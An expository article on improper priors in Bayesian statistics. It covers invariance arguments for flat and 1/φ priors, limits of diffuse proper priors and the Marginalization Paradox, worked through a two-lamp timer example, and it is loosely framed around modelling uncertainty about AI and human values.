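# Improper priors and the Marginalization Paradox in Bayesian models of AI value uncertainty

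## Priors, ignorance and models of values

Suppose someone wants to predict the choices of an agent, such as a stranger, a foreign government or an AI system, but knows nothing about what it values. Bayesian statistics treats learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence, so this person needs a starting distribution over the things the agent might want, and would like one that expresses complete ignorance. The oldest proposal is to weight every possibility equally. If the range of possibilities is infinite, the result is an *improper prior*, a weighting whose total is infinite and which is therefore not a probability distribution. Statisticians have long used improper priors, often with sensible results. But in the early 1970s, Dawid, Stone and Zidek showed that two seemingly correct calculations from the same improper prior can give different answers. This result, the Marginalization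 Paradox, casts doubt on the idea that an improper prior can represent ignorance about values or anything else.

### Bayes' rule with and without a proper prior

In a simple example, a new colleague prefers either tea or coffee, and the only evidence is what she orders. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, here 0.5 each. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Here, a tea-lover orders tea 80% of the time and a coffee-lover 30%. If she orders tea, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the tea hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the coffee hypothesis. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives the *posterior*, about 0.73 and 0.27. This posterior is the prior for her next order, and a second tea raises the probability that she prefers tea to about 0.88.

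Only the ratio of the prior weights matters. Starting weights of 1 and 1, or 500 and 500, both give 0.73, because the final division cancels any common factor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose *Theory of Probability* (1939) founded the "objective" school of Bayesian statistics, expressed the rule by saying that posterior probabilities are proportional to the product of prior and likelihood (quoted in Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, 2008).

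Let θ be how many pounds more the colleague would pay for tea than for coffee, negative if she would pay more for coffee. For a continuous unknown like θ, a *density* assigns probability per unit, so the area under its curve over an interval is the probability of that interval. If probability is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the density there is 1/20, and the probability that θ lies between 2 and 5 is 3/20. A prior is *proper* if its total is 1 and *improper* if its total is infinite. Jones's *Improper priors* gives the standard example of an improper prior, a constant density over the whole real line. The area under it is infinite however small the positive constant, so rescaling the density cannot make the area 1.

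The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* show that no probability distribution is uniform over the real line. A uniform distribution would give every unit interval (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on in both directions) the same probability *p*. If *p* were positive, any collection of more than 1/*p* intervals would have a total probability above 1, so *p* must be 0. But the intervals together cover the line, so by the axiom of countable additivity the probability of the line is the sum of their probabilities, which is 0 and not 1. The same argument, with single items in place of intervals, rules out a uniform distribution over any countably infinite list, such as the whole numbers or all the goals that can be written in English.

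Bayes' rule can still produce a proper posterior from an improper prior. Suppose a measurement of θ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and the reading is 3. If the prior is constant, its product with the likelihood has a finite area. Dividing by that area gives a normal distribution centred on 3, with 95% of its probability between about 1.04 and 4.96. Statisticians call the result a *formal posterior* and often defend it as the limit of the posteriors from increasingly diffuse proper priors.

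Sometimes the total stays infinite and there is no formal posterior. One proposed ignorance prior for an unknown chance *p* of success is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Robert and colleagues point out that it gives no posterior after only successes or only failures. If *p* is the chance that the colleague orders tea, the statistician has no posterior until the colleague has ordered each drink at least once.

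One could also keep the uniform distribution and drop countable additivity, requiring only that probabilities add up over finitely many disjoint events. Every bounded interval then has probability zero, while the whole line has probability one. This can lead to odd behaviour even where the posterior is proper, and the *Remarks* give an example. The unknown θ has a proper prior with mean 2, the unknown λ has a flat prior over the positive numbers, and the data are a single count with mean λθ. Integrating over the possible values of λ, a step called *marginalization*, leaves a posterior for θ with mean 1, whatever the count was. Someone using this prior therefore knows before seeing the data that the estimate will fall from 2 to 1. This cannot happen with a proper prior, because the posterior means, averaged over the possible data, must equal the prior mean.

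### Why ignorance suggests a flat prior or a 1/φ prior

The appeal of these priors starts from Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives each possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. Even for a finite list, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. Life gets probability 1/2 if the options are life or no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets. The same problem arises for continuous quantities. A prior that is flat in θ is not flat in $e^\theta$, so "equal weight" has little meaning until one chooses a scale.

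Invariance arguments try to do the picking. Kass and Wasserman describe two statisticians. One records a measurement *X* that varies normally around an unknown θ. The other has put the zero of her scale somewhere else, records *Y* = *X* + *a*, and so has θ + *a* as her unknown. Their problems have the same form, and if neither knows anything more, they should use the same prior density π. But her unknown is only his under another label, so her weight at θ + *a* has to equal his weight at θ:

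$$\pi(\theta + a) = \pi(\theta) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Only a constant satisfies this. A flat prior is what remains if the zero of the scale carries no information.

For the unit of a scale, the physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, uses two observers whose watches run at different speeds. Both count events in the same random process and want its rate. If the first observer's rate is φ, the second's is *q*φ, where *q* depends on the watches. Both are equally ignorant of the time scale, so both should use the same density *f*. The change of unit stretches the axis by *q* and thins the density by the same factor, so

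$$f(\varphi) = q\, f(q\varphi).$$

Setting φ = 1 gives *f*(*q*) = *f*(1)/*q*, so the prior is proportional to 1/φ. It is flat in the logarithm of φ, so it puts as much weight between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Its integral diverges both near zero and at infinity.

Jeffreys had arrived at both rules earlier, with a constant density for quantities that can take any real value and 1/σ for positive ones such as an unknown standard deviation σ. He chose 1/σ mainly because it keeps its form under powers, so a statistician who works with σ² instead of σ gets the same kind of prior. For example, some ways of measuring the charge of an electron give *e* and others *e*², and the choice of apparatus shouldn't change the conclusion. Robert and colleagues object that many other transformations keep a quantity positive but do not preserve the rule. Jaynes answers that 1/σ is the right prior only for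 quantities that set the scale of a problem, not for all positive quantities.

These arguments constrain the prior less than the equations suggest. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor leaves the posterior unchanged, so one could require the two statisticians' priors to be proportional rather than equal. Kass and Wasserman note that this weaker requirement admits many more priors. When the scale's zero point is shifted, for example, $e^{k\theta}$ satisfies it for any *k*. With the normal measurement above, this prior would always centre the posterior *k* units above the reading, which hardly looks like ignorance. One can exclude it by also requiring that reversing the scale's direction change nothing, but that extra symmetry needs its own justification.

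The ambiguity is worse when a centre μ and a spread σ are both unknown. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a general rule that derives the prior from how sharply the data discriminate between neighbouring parameter values. For this problem the rule gives 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected that prior in favour of 1/σ because its extension to several means implied that, with 30 observations in all, the uncertainty about one mean would be no greater when estimating ten means than when estimating one. Jaynes also derived 1/σ, from a transformation that shifts μ and stretches only the deviations of the data from μ. Rescaling and shifting every recorded number instead gives 1/σ² again. A statistician could do this without knowing μ, whereas Jaynes's transformation requires knowing it. The requirement that "the zero and the unit should not matter"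 therefore has at least two readings, which lead to different priors.

Neither author claimed without qualification that these priors describe anyone's actual state of mind. Jaynes calls complete ignorance an idealisation, because moving the origin from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would change any earthly problem, and the symmetry holds only over the range where the person is ignorant. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* likewise treats the 1/φ prior as the limit of a proper one that extends several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. Jeffreys's view changed over time, as Kass and Wasserman document. In 1931 he held that a given body of data fixes exactly one probability for a proposition. By the 1950s he was willing to let international agreement settle the choice among equally good priors, as it does the choice of units. A former student, in *Comment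 on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), recalls that Jeffreys accepted a uniform prior over the whole line if it gave a sensible posterior.

This is a defence of improper priors as tools, and critics of the ignorance reading can accept much of it. The philosopher of science John Norton argues that no prior should be called an "ignorance prior", because probabilities over a complete set of alternatives must sum to one and so cannot express ignorance about all of them. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) cites Lindley's view that the rules of probability require every prior to be proper, and Bernardo and Smith's view that an improper limit can serve as an approximation but has no special standing as a representation of "prior ignorance".

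### Utility functions have no natural zero or unit

The invariance arguments look promising for values because of how decision theorists represent values. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Suppose outcomes *A*, *B* and *C* have utilities 0, 6 and 10. If the agent can have *B* for certain or a gamble with an even chance of *A* or *C*, it takes *B*, because the gamble's expected utility is 5. If the chance of *C* rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 7 and the agent takes the gamble.

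Now multiply every utility by 3 and add 20, which gives 20, 38 and 50. The even gamble is worth 35 against 38 for *B*, and the 70% gamble is worth 41. Both choices are the same as before. This holds in general: for any positive *a* and any *b*, replacing *u* by *au* + *b* multiplies every difference in expected utility by *a*, so no difference changes sign. What survives is the ratio

$$\frac{u(B) - u(A)}{u(C) - u(A)} = 0.6,$$

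the probability of *C* at which the agent is indifferent between *B* and the gamble. Two utility functions that differ only in zero and unit describe the same agent, and uncertainty about which of them is correct isn't uncertainty about anything.

The arbitrary zero of a utility scale does not by itself justify a flat prior over utilities. Moving the zero shifts all the utilities by the same amount, so a prior over *u*(*A*) and *u*(*B*) that is unaffected by the shift can still be any function of the difference *d* = *u*(*B*) − *u*(*A*), and need not be flat in *d*. Jaynes makes the general point that transformations with fewer free parameters than the problem has unknowns fix the prior only in part. The zero of *d* is not arbitrary, since it marks indifference between *A* and *B*. Requiring a prior on *d* alone to be unaffected by a change of unit does constrain it, but makes its density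 proportional to 1/|*d*| on each side of zero, which is not flat. A flat prior on how much better *B* is than *A* therefore needs some further justification.

### Whose uncertainty, and about whose values

An AI system that is unsure what people prefer has a prior over human utilities, updates it on what people choose or permit, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. One example is the off-switch game, in which an AI can act at once or first let a human veto the action.

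A person may also be unsure what an AI wants. In this case, the person has a prior over the AI's own utility function and uses it to predict what the AI will do, for instance by treating the AI's desires as a random sample from all possible desires.

The two models require different things of a prior, mainly because different evidence is available. An AI that watches people choose can multiply its prior by a likelihood, so an improper prior may well yield a proper posterior. Even then, Kass and Wasserman think it dangerous to trust any default prior when the data are few relative to the number of unknowns. An observer thinking about an AI that nobody has built yet has no data, and an improper prior alone does not give the probabilities the observer wants. Let *d* again be how much more the AI values *B* than *A*, with a flat prior. The AI prefers *B* if *d* is positive, but the prior gives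 infinite weight to both positive and negative values of *d*. The probability that the AI prefers *B* is 1/2 if the prior is cut off at −*L* and *L*, but 2/3 if it is cut off at −*L* and 2*L*, however large *L* is.

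## How ever more diffuse priors lead to an improper one

One defence of an improper prior is that it is a limit of diffuse proper priors, and so can serve as shorthand for a very wide one. The exact width supposedly hardly affects the posterior, so using a flat prior saves the trouble of choosing a width. This defence requires the posterior from the proper prior to approach the formal posterior as the prior widens. It nearly always does for any fixed observation, but it sometimes doesn't for the observations that the wide prior itself makes likely. This difference will matter for the Marginalization Paradox.

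### A normal prior that keeps widening

Take again a measurement *x* of an unknown θ, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and give θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The prior times the likelihood is

$$e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}\; e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2} \;\propto\; \exp\left[-\frac12\left(\left(1+\frac{1}{\tau^2}\right)\theta^2 - 2x\theta\right)\right],$$

where the right-hand side drops a factor that does not involve θ. Completing the square shows that this is a normal density with

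$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2 x}{1+\tau^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the reading and the prior mean of 0, with weights τ²/(1 + τ²) and 1/(1 + τ²). Suppose the reading is 3. At τ = 1 the weights are equal and the posterior mean is 1.5. At τ = 10 the prior mean has a weight of 1/101, and the posterior mean is 2.97. As τ grows, the posterior mean tends to 3 and the variance to 1, which are the mean and variance of the formal posterior from a flat prior.

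Although the posteriors converge to a distribution, the priors do not. The density of the normal prior never exceeds 0.4/τ, so an interval of length *L* has a probability of at most 0.4*L*/τ, which goes to zero as τ grows. The range from −10 to 10 has a probability of 0.68 at τ = 10, but only 0.08 at τ = 100 and 0.008 at τ = 1,000. Half of the probability moves towards plus infinity and half towards minus infinity. A limiting distribution would have to give every unit interval probability zero, which no probability distribution on the line can do. Bioche and Druilhet (2013), in *Approximation of improper priors*, prove that whenever a sequence of proper priors has an improper limit, in a special sense of "limit" explained below, the probability of every bounded range goes to zero.

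### The size of the error depends on the data

With a flat prior, the posterior mean is *x* itself. The normal prior's posterior mean falls short of it by

$$x - \frac{\tau^2 x}{1+\tau^2} = \frac{x}{1+\tau^2}.$$

The gap between the posterior mean and the flat-prior answer shrinks to zero as τ grows with the reading fixed, but it grows without bound as the reading grows with τ fixed. At τ = 10, a reading of 1,000 gives a posterior mean of about 990, almost ten standard deviations from the flat-prior answer of 1,000, so the two posteriors barely overlap. Widening the prior only increases the reading needed to produce the same gap. A gap of 10 always occurs at a reading of 10(1 + τ²), which is 100,010 when τ = 100.

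Someone whose prior really is the one with τ = 10 need not worry much about a reading of 1,000. Before measuring, this person expects *x* to be normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + τ², the variance of θ plus that of the error. A reading of 1,000 is then about a hundred standard deviations out. Over the readings this person does expect, the root-mean-square gap is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}{1+\tau^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}},$$

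or about 0.1 at τ = 10.

| τ | Posterior mean if *x* = 3 | Posterior mean if *x* = 1,000 | Root-mean-square gap over expected readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 500 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 990.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.9997 | 999.9 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.999997 | 999.999 | 0.001 |

"The limit of the posteriors" can therefore mean several things. Let *d*(*x*) be the *total variation distance* between the proper prior's posterior after a reading *x* and a proposed limit. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

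- The proposed posterior is a *pointwise limit* if *d*(*x*) tends to zero for each fixed *x*.
- It is a *uniform limit* if the largest *d*(*x*) over all possible readings tends to zero.
- It is a *probability limit* if the average of *d*(*x*) tends to zero, where the average is over the readings expected under the proper prior. Because *d*(*x*) cannot exceed 1, this is the same as saying that *d*(*x*) is very probably small.

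In the normal example, the flat-prior posterior is a pointwise limit and a probability limit but not a uniform one. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, notes that Jeffreys and Jaynes both used pointwise limits to justify formal posteriors, and credits the probability limit to Mervyn Stone, one of the discoverers of the paradox. A uniform limit is always both a pointwise limit and a probability limit, but a pointwise limit need not be a probability limit. The clearest example of this needs only a small change to the normal prior.

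### Which improper prior a sequence approaches

That example calls for a way to say that a sequence of proper priors approaches a particular improper one, even though the probability of every bounded range is vanishing. Since a constant factor in the prior does not affect the posterior, Bioche and Druilhet allow each prior in the sequence its own multiplier. If some choice of multipliers makes the rescaled weights converge on every bounded range, the priors converge to the resulting limit. (The authors call this "q-vague" convergence.) For the normal priors centred on 0, the multiplier is τ√(2π), and

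$$\tau\sqrt{2\pi}\times\frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2} = e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2} \to 1,$$

which is the flat prior. In effect, the definition ignores probabilities and follows their ratios. At τ = 10, θ is 1.16 times as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 5 and 6. At τ = 100 the ratio is 1.0015, although both probabilities have become much smaller.

Bioche and Druilhet prove that a sequence has at most one limit of this kind, up to a constant factor, and that relabelling the parameter does not change it. If θ is the logarithm of a positive quantity φ, the widening normal priors on θ converge to the flat prior on θ, which is the same prior as 1/φ on φ. Uniform priors on φ from 0 to an ever higher upper bound converge instead to a flat prior on φ. Both sequences become more diffuse, so making the prior "very diffuse" does not determine which improper prior will result.

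Large variance is also not a reliable guide to whether a sequence of priors is approaching an improper one. If the priors cover the whole line and have a fixed mean, their variance must grow without bound for the limit to be improper. But for a positive θ, Bioche and Druilhet give a sequence of gamma distributions that converges to the improper prior 1/θ while the mean and variance both shrink to zero. These distributions concentrate near zero, but on a logarithmic scale they spread over more and more orders of magnitude.

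Another of their examples is the prior proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for an unknown chance *p*, such as the chance that the colleague orders tea. It is the limit of beta distributions whose two equal parameters tend to zero. When both parameters are 0.01, the distribution gives a probability of over 95% that she orders the same drink at least 99% of the time. The priors that lead to this supposed expression of ignorance therefore make it almost certain that she nearly always orders the same drink. If *p* can be exactly 0 or 1, the same sequence has a proper limit, with probability 1/2 on each of these values.

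Now move the centre of the normal prior as it widens, so that both its mean and its variance are τ². With the multiplier τ√(2π)·*e*^(τ²/2), the density becomes

$$e^{\theta-\theta^2/2\tau^2} \to e^{\theta}.$$

This is the exponential prior that a weak interpretation of shift invariance allowed in the previous section. The posterior mean is τ²(*x* + 1)/(1 + τ²), which tends to *x* + 1 as τ grows. For a reading of 3, it is 3.96 at τ = 10 and approaches 4, whereas the priors centred on 0 gave a limit of 3. Bioche and Druilhet show that when the means of normal priors go to infinity, the limit depends on the ratio of the mean to the variance. If the ratio goes to zero, the limit is flat. If it goes to a positive constant *c*, the limit is proportional to *e*^(*c*θ), and if it grows without bound, there is no limit.

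The rescaled limit also loses information about where the probability went. Normal priors with mean τ and variance τ² become flat as τ grows, because the ratio of mean to variance, 1/τ, goes to 0. But under each of these priors, θ is positive with probability 0.84, compared with 0.5 under the priors centred on 0. A flat prior can therefore equally well represent someone who is undecided about the sign of θ and someone who is fairly confident that it is positive. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) shows that this is general. The improper limit describes how a sequence of priors behaves inside the parameter space after rescaling, which is independent of how the probability collects at the edges of that space.

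### When the pointwise limit is a poor approximation

The sequence that leads to *e*^θ separates the pointwise limit from the probability limit. The pointwise limit is a normal distribution centred on *x* + 1. But someone whose prior has mean τ² and variance τ² expects a reading near τ². At τ = 10 this is a reading of about 100, give or take 10, and the posterior mean after a reading of exactly 100 is

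$$\frac{100 \times 101}{101} = 100.$$

The upward shift of 1 has disappeared because the prior is centred on 100, so it does not move the estimate away from a reading of 100. Over the readings expected under the prior, the root-mean-square difference between the posterior mean and *x* is 1/√(1 + τ²), just as with the priors centred on 0. This difference tends to 0 as τ grows, so the probability limit is centred on *x*, as it is with a flat prior.

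Wallstrom, who takes this example from Stone, explains the disagreement by noting that, for each τ, the proper prior closely resembles *e*^θ only over a range around zero. This range widens as τ grows and eventually includes any given reading, which is why the pointwise limit exists. But the expected readings move away from zero faster than the range widens, so they always fall outside it. At τ = 10, a reading of 3 is more than nine standard deviations below the expected reading.

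Whether this counts against pointwise limits depends on what a prior is for. In *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, Druilhet argues that if the unknown is drawn from the wide prior, widening the prior changes which data are likely, so it is a mistake to hold *x* fixed while taking the limit. If the unknown is a fixed quantity and the prior is only a device for making inferences about it, he argues, the prior has no influence on the data and holding *x* fixed is correct. This is a fair defence of pointwise limits for statisticians who treat the prior as a device, but it does not help anyone who wants the improper prior to represent a state of belief. For example, an approximation that works only for readings near zero is useless to someone who believes that θ is about 100, give or take 10.

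### The criterion of Berger, Bernardo and Sun

Pointwise convergence also rules out very little. If we restrict any improper prior with a proper formal posterior to a bounded range, then expand that range to cover the whole parameter space, the resulting posteriors always converge pointwise to the formal posterior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun proved this in 2009, as Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié report. The posteriors converge for the prior *e*^θ just as they do for the flat prior.

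Berger, Bernardo and Sun therefore proposed a stricter requirement. They measure the error for each dataset by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities and is zero only if the densities agree. They then average this error over the data expected under the truncated prior. With π*ₙ* for the truncated prior and *mₙ* for the distribution of data it implies, the expected logarithmic error must vanish:

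$$\int m_n(x)\left[\int \pi_n(\theta\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta\mid x)}\,d\theta\right]dx \;\to\; 0.$$

An improper prior is *permissible* if this holds for at least one expanding sequence of bounded ranges. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié extend the definition to proper priors that approach the improper one without a sharp cut-off, provided their rescaled densities rise steadily towards it, as those of the widening normal priors do.

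For the normal priors centred on 0, the inner integral is

$$\frac12\left[\log\left(1+\frac{1}{\tau^2}\right) - \frac{1}{1+\tau^2} + \frac{x^2}{(1+\tau^2)^2}\right].$$

Because of the last term, the error again grows with the reading. But the average of *x*² over the expected readings is 1 + τ², so on average the last two terms cancel and leave ½ log(1 + 1/τ²). This is 0.35 at τ = 1 and 0.005 at τ = 10, and it goes to zero as τ grows. Cutting the flat prior off at −*L* and *L* also works, with an expected error of roughly 0.9/*L*, because truncation matters only for readings close to the two ends. The flat prior is permissible for this measurement. For the priors with mean and variance both equal to τ², the same calculation gives an expected error that falls towards ½ rather than zero.

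No other sequence of proper priors would make *e*^θ permissible. For any true θ, the probability that θ exceeds the reading is 1/2, because the error is as likely to be negative as positive. The formal posterior from *e*^θ is centred one standard deviation above the reading, so it gives this event a probability of 0.84 whatever the reading. Under a proper prior, the event's posterior probability, averaged over the expected readings, must equal its probability averaged over θ, which is 1/2. The posterior from any proper prior therefore differs from the formal one by at least 0.34 on average. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call a formal posterior *strongly inconsistent* if, for some event, the lowest posterior probability over all possible data exceeds the highest probability given any parameter value. They prove that a prior leading to such a posterior cannot be permissible, a result that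 Berger, Bernardo and Sun had suggested from examples.

Even a flat prior can fail in this way. In an example that Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié take from Fraser, Monette and Ng, θ is an unknown positive whole number. The observation *x* is 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down (but never below 1), each with probability 1/3. For every θ, *x* is smaller than θ with probability at most 1/3. Given *x*, the possible values of θ are 2*x*, 2*x* + 1, and half of *x* rounded down (again never below 1). The flat prior makes these three values equally likely, so the posterior probability that *x* is smaller than θ is 2/3 for every *x*.

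Suppose a proper prior gives equal probability to the numbers from 1 to *N*. If *x* is above *N*/2, then 2*x* and 2*x* + 1 exceed *N*, so θ must be half of *x*. This happens about half the time, because θ is above *N*/4 with probability 3/4, and in that case *x* is 2θ or 2θ + 1 with probability 2/3. In the normal example, the share of expected readings near the ends of the truncated range shrank toward zero as the range widened. Here the upper end affects about half of the data whether *N* is 1,000 or 1,000,000, because there are always about as many numbers between *N*/2 and *N* as below *N*/2.

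A prior that passes the criterion does not necessarily give sensible inferences. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié test the prior 1 + *e*^θ on the same normal measurement. Between −10 and 10, the constant part of this prior has a total weight of 20 and the exponential part about 22,000, so the truncated prior is concentrated near its upper end. With ranges from −*n* to *n*, the expected error does not vanish as *n* grows. It does go to zero if the lower end is −*e*^(2*n*) instead (about −485 million for *n* = 10), because the constant part then dominates and nearly all the expected readings are large negative numbers, for which the prior is practically flat.

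The prior 1 + *e*^θ is therefore permissible, even though a reading of 3 gives a posterior mean of 3.97. The posterior probability that θ exceeds the reading is still above 1/2 for every reading, though only negligibly so for very negative ones. The example also refutes an informal conjecture by Berger, Bernardo and Sun that the choice of ranges makes no difference. This is awkward for someone who hoped the limit would justify the prior, because whether 1 + *e*^θ is a good approximation depends on which proper prior they started with.

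The logarithmic criterion is somewhat stricter than a probability limit. A small expected logarithmic error guarantees a small average total variation distance (at most 0.05 in the normal example at τ = 10). The converse does not hold, because rare but severe mismatches can add heavily to the logarithmic error. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct a case in which the average distance goes to zero while the expected logarithmic error tends to 4.

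### Akaike's priors that depend on the data

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike drew a different lesson from non-uniform convergence. In 1980 he argued that an improper prior is better understood as the limit of proper priors that adapt to the data, as Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017) report in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*. He warned that a wide prior fixed in advance can be grossly wrong about where the data will fall, which makes the inferences worse. Lindqvist and Taraldsen illustrate this with an unknown rate whose prior is uniform from 0 to 500. The posterior is indistinguishable from its limit under a flat prior when one of the observed waiting times is 1, but visibly different when that time is 0.001, because such a short wait suggests a rate near or above 500. They add that Bioche and Druilhet's results on the convergence of posteriors do not address whether that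 convergence is uniform in the data.

For the normal measurement, let the prior adapt to the data by centring it on the reading *x*, with variance τ². The posterior mean is then *x* for every reading and every τ, and the posterior variance is τ²/(1 + τ²) as before. At τ = 10, a reading of 1,000 gives a mean of 1,000 instead of 990. The posterior now differs from the flat-prior posterior only in its variance, and this difference is the same for all readings, so the posterior converges uniformly to the flat-prior posterior as τ grows.

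This explains well why flat priors often give good answers, because they behave like a moderately wide prior centred wherever the data turned out to be. But nobody can hold such a prior before the measurement, because its centre is unknown until then. It also doesn't imply any probabilities for the reading, because multiplying it by the likelihood and integrating over θ gives 1/√(2π(1 + τ²)) for every *x*, a constant whose integral over all possible readings is infinite.

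## The Marginalization Paradox step by step

So far, the test of an improper prior has been whether it approximates a proper one. The Marginalization Paradox concerns whether two calculations that share an improper prior agree with each other. Stone and Dawid published the first example of a disagreement in 1972. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973), in *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference*, showed that such disagreements arise in a range of routine statistical problems and could not arise with proper priors. In the published discussion of that paper, the statistician Dennis Lindley retracted the part of his 1965 textbook that allowed improper priors. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017), in *Improper posteriors are not improper*, quote his verdict that "impropriety must go".

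Stone, Dawid and Zidek introduced the word "paradox" in their 1973 paper and later regretted using it. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, they reserve the word for a conflict that disappears on closer inspection and say they would now call theirs an inconsistency.

### Two lifetimes on an uncalibrated timer

Suppose an engineer tests one lamp of each of two types, measuring how long each lasts with a timer that runs at an unknown speed. The measured lifetimes *X* and *Y* are independent, and each is exponentially distributed, which means that the lamp has a constant chance of failing per unit of time, called its rate. The average lifetime is 1 divided by the rate. The first lamp has rate θφ and the second has rate φ, so lamps of the second type last θ times as long on average. The engineer wants to know θ. The other unknown, φ, depends on the timer's speed and is a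 *nuisance parameter*, meaning that it affects the data but isn't what the engineer wants to learn.

The engineer has a proper prior π(θ) from experience with similar lamps, but has no idea how fast the timer runs and so gives φ a flat prior over the positive numbers. The joint density of the two recorded lifetimes is

$$f(x,y\mid\theta,\varphi)=\theta\varphi\,e^{-\theta\varphi x}\cdot\varphi\,e^{-\varphi y}=\theta\varphi^2e^{-\varphi(\theta x+y)}.$$

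A Bayesian known as B1 uses both lifetimes. B1 multiplies this density by the prior and integrates over φ:

$$\pi(\theta)\,\theta\int_0^\infty \varphi^2e^{-\varphi(\theta x+y)}\,d\varphi=\frac{2\,\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta x+y)^3}.$$

With *z* = *y*/*x*, the denominator is *x*³(θ + *z*)³. The factor 2/*x*³ is the same for every θ, so it cancels when B1 normalises, leaving

$$\text{B1:}\qquad \pi(\theta\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta+z)^3}.$$

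B1's answer depends on the two lifetimes only through their ratio. This seems reasonable, since an uncalibrated timer can show how the two lifetimes compare but not whether either is long or short.

Another Bayesian, B2, has the same prior for θ but learns only *z*. The ratio exceeds *z* when *Y* exceeds *zX*. For a given *x* this has probability *e*^(−φ*zx*), and averaging over *X* gives

$$P(Z>z)=\int_0^\infty\theta\varphi\,e^{-\theta\varphi x}\,e^{-\varphi zx}\,dx=\frac{\theta}{\theta+z}.$$

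The timer's speed has dropped out. Differentiating gives *z* the density θ/(θ + *z*)², which involves no unknown but θ. B2 therefore has no use for a prior on φ and gets

$$\text{B2:}\qquad \pi(\theta\mid z)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta+z)^2}.$$

Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability, and the second lamp lasts twice as long as the first, so *z* = 2. B1's weights are 1/27 for θ = 1 and 4/216 = 1/54 for θ = 4, so B1's probability of θ = 1 is 2/3. B2's weights are 1/9 and 4/36 = 1/9, so B2's probability of θ = 1 is 1/2. B1 had the individual lifetimes but used only their ratio.

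### Why no prior on θ reconciles B1 and B2

B1's posterior contains an extra factor of 1/(θ + *z*). If both Bayesians use the same prior π(θ), this factor cancels only when π(θ) puts all its probability on a single value, which means θ is known before seeing the data.

Perhaps B2 should have used a different prior, one that includes whatever B1's flat prior on φ implied about θ. For the two possible values of θ, the extra factor multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by (4 + *z*)/(1 + *z*). At *z* = 2 this is 2, so B2 would match B1 by starting with a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the required starting point changes with the data:

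| *z* | B1's probability of θ = 1 | B2's probability of θ = 1 | Prior probability B2 would need to match B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

B1's posterior is a function of *z* alone, yet no prior for θ, combined with the correct distribution of *z*, produces it, which is what Stone and Dawid meant by "un-Bayesian". To match it, B2 would have to choose the prior after seeing *z*.

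B1 always gives θ = 1 a higher probability than B2 does. Since the distribution of *z* depends only on θ, we can calculate B1's average probability of θ = 1 without assuming anything about the timer. It is about 0.72 if θ is 1 and about 0.54 if θ is 4. The overall average is 0.63, although B1's prior probability was 0.5. B2's average is exactly 0.5, as it must be with a proper prior.

### Why proper priors cannot produce the conflict

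Replace the flat prior on φ with any density *h*(φ). Lindqvist and Taraldsen integrate the joint density over both *x* and φ, which gives each pair of θ and *z* the weight

$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta+z)^2}\int_0^\infty h(\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

If *h* is proper, the integral is 1 and the posterior given *z* matches B2's, whatever the shape of *h*. If *h* is flat, the integral is infinite, so every value of θ has infinite weight and normalising means dividing infinity by infinity.

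When *h* is proper, B1 and B2 can still give different probabilities after a particular test. If the engineer knows roughly how fast the timer runs, the length of *x* is itself evidence about the first lamp, and only B1 has that evidence. But B2's posterior must be the average of B1's posteriors over the values of *x* that could accompany the observed *z*. If B1's posterior were the same for all those values, the average would equal it, and B1 and B2 would agree. So with a proper prior, B1 can differ from B2 only by using something in the data besides *z*. This also holds for a flat prior cut off at some large bound, because B1's posterior then depends on *x*. With the full flat prior, B1's posterior depends only on *z* but still differs from B2's.

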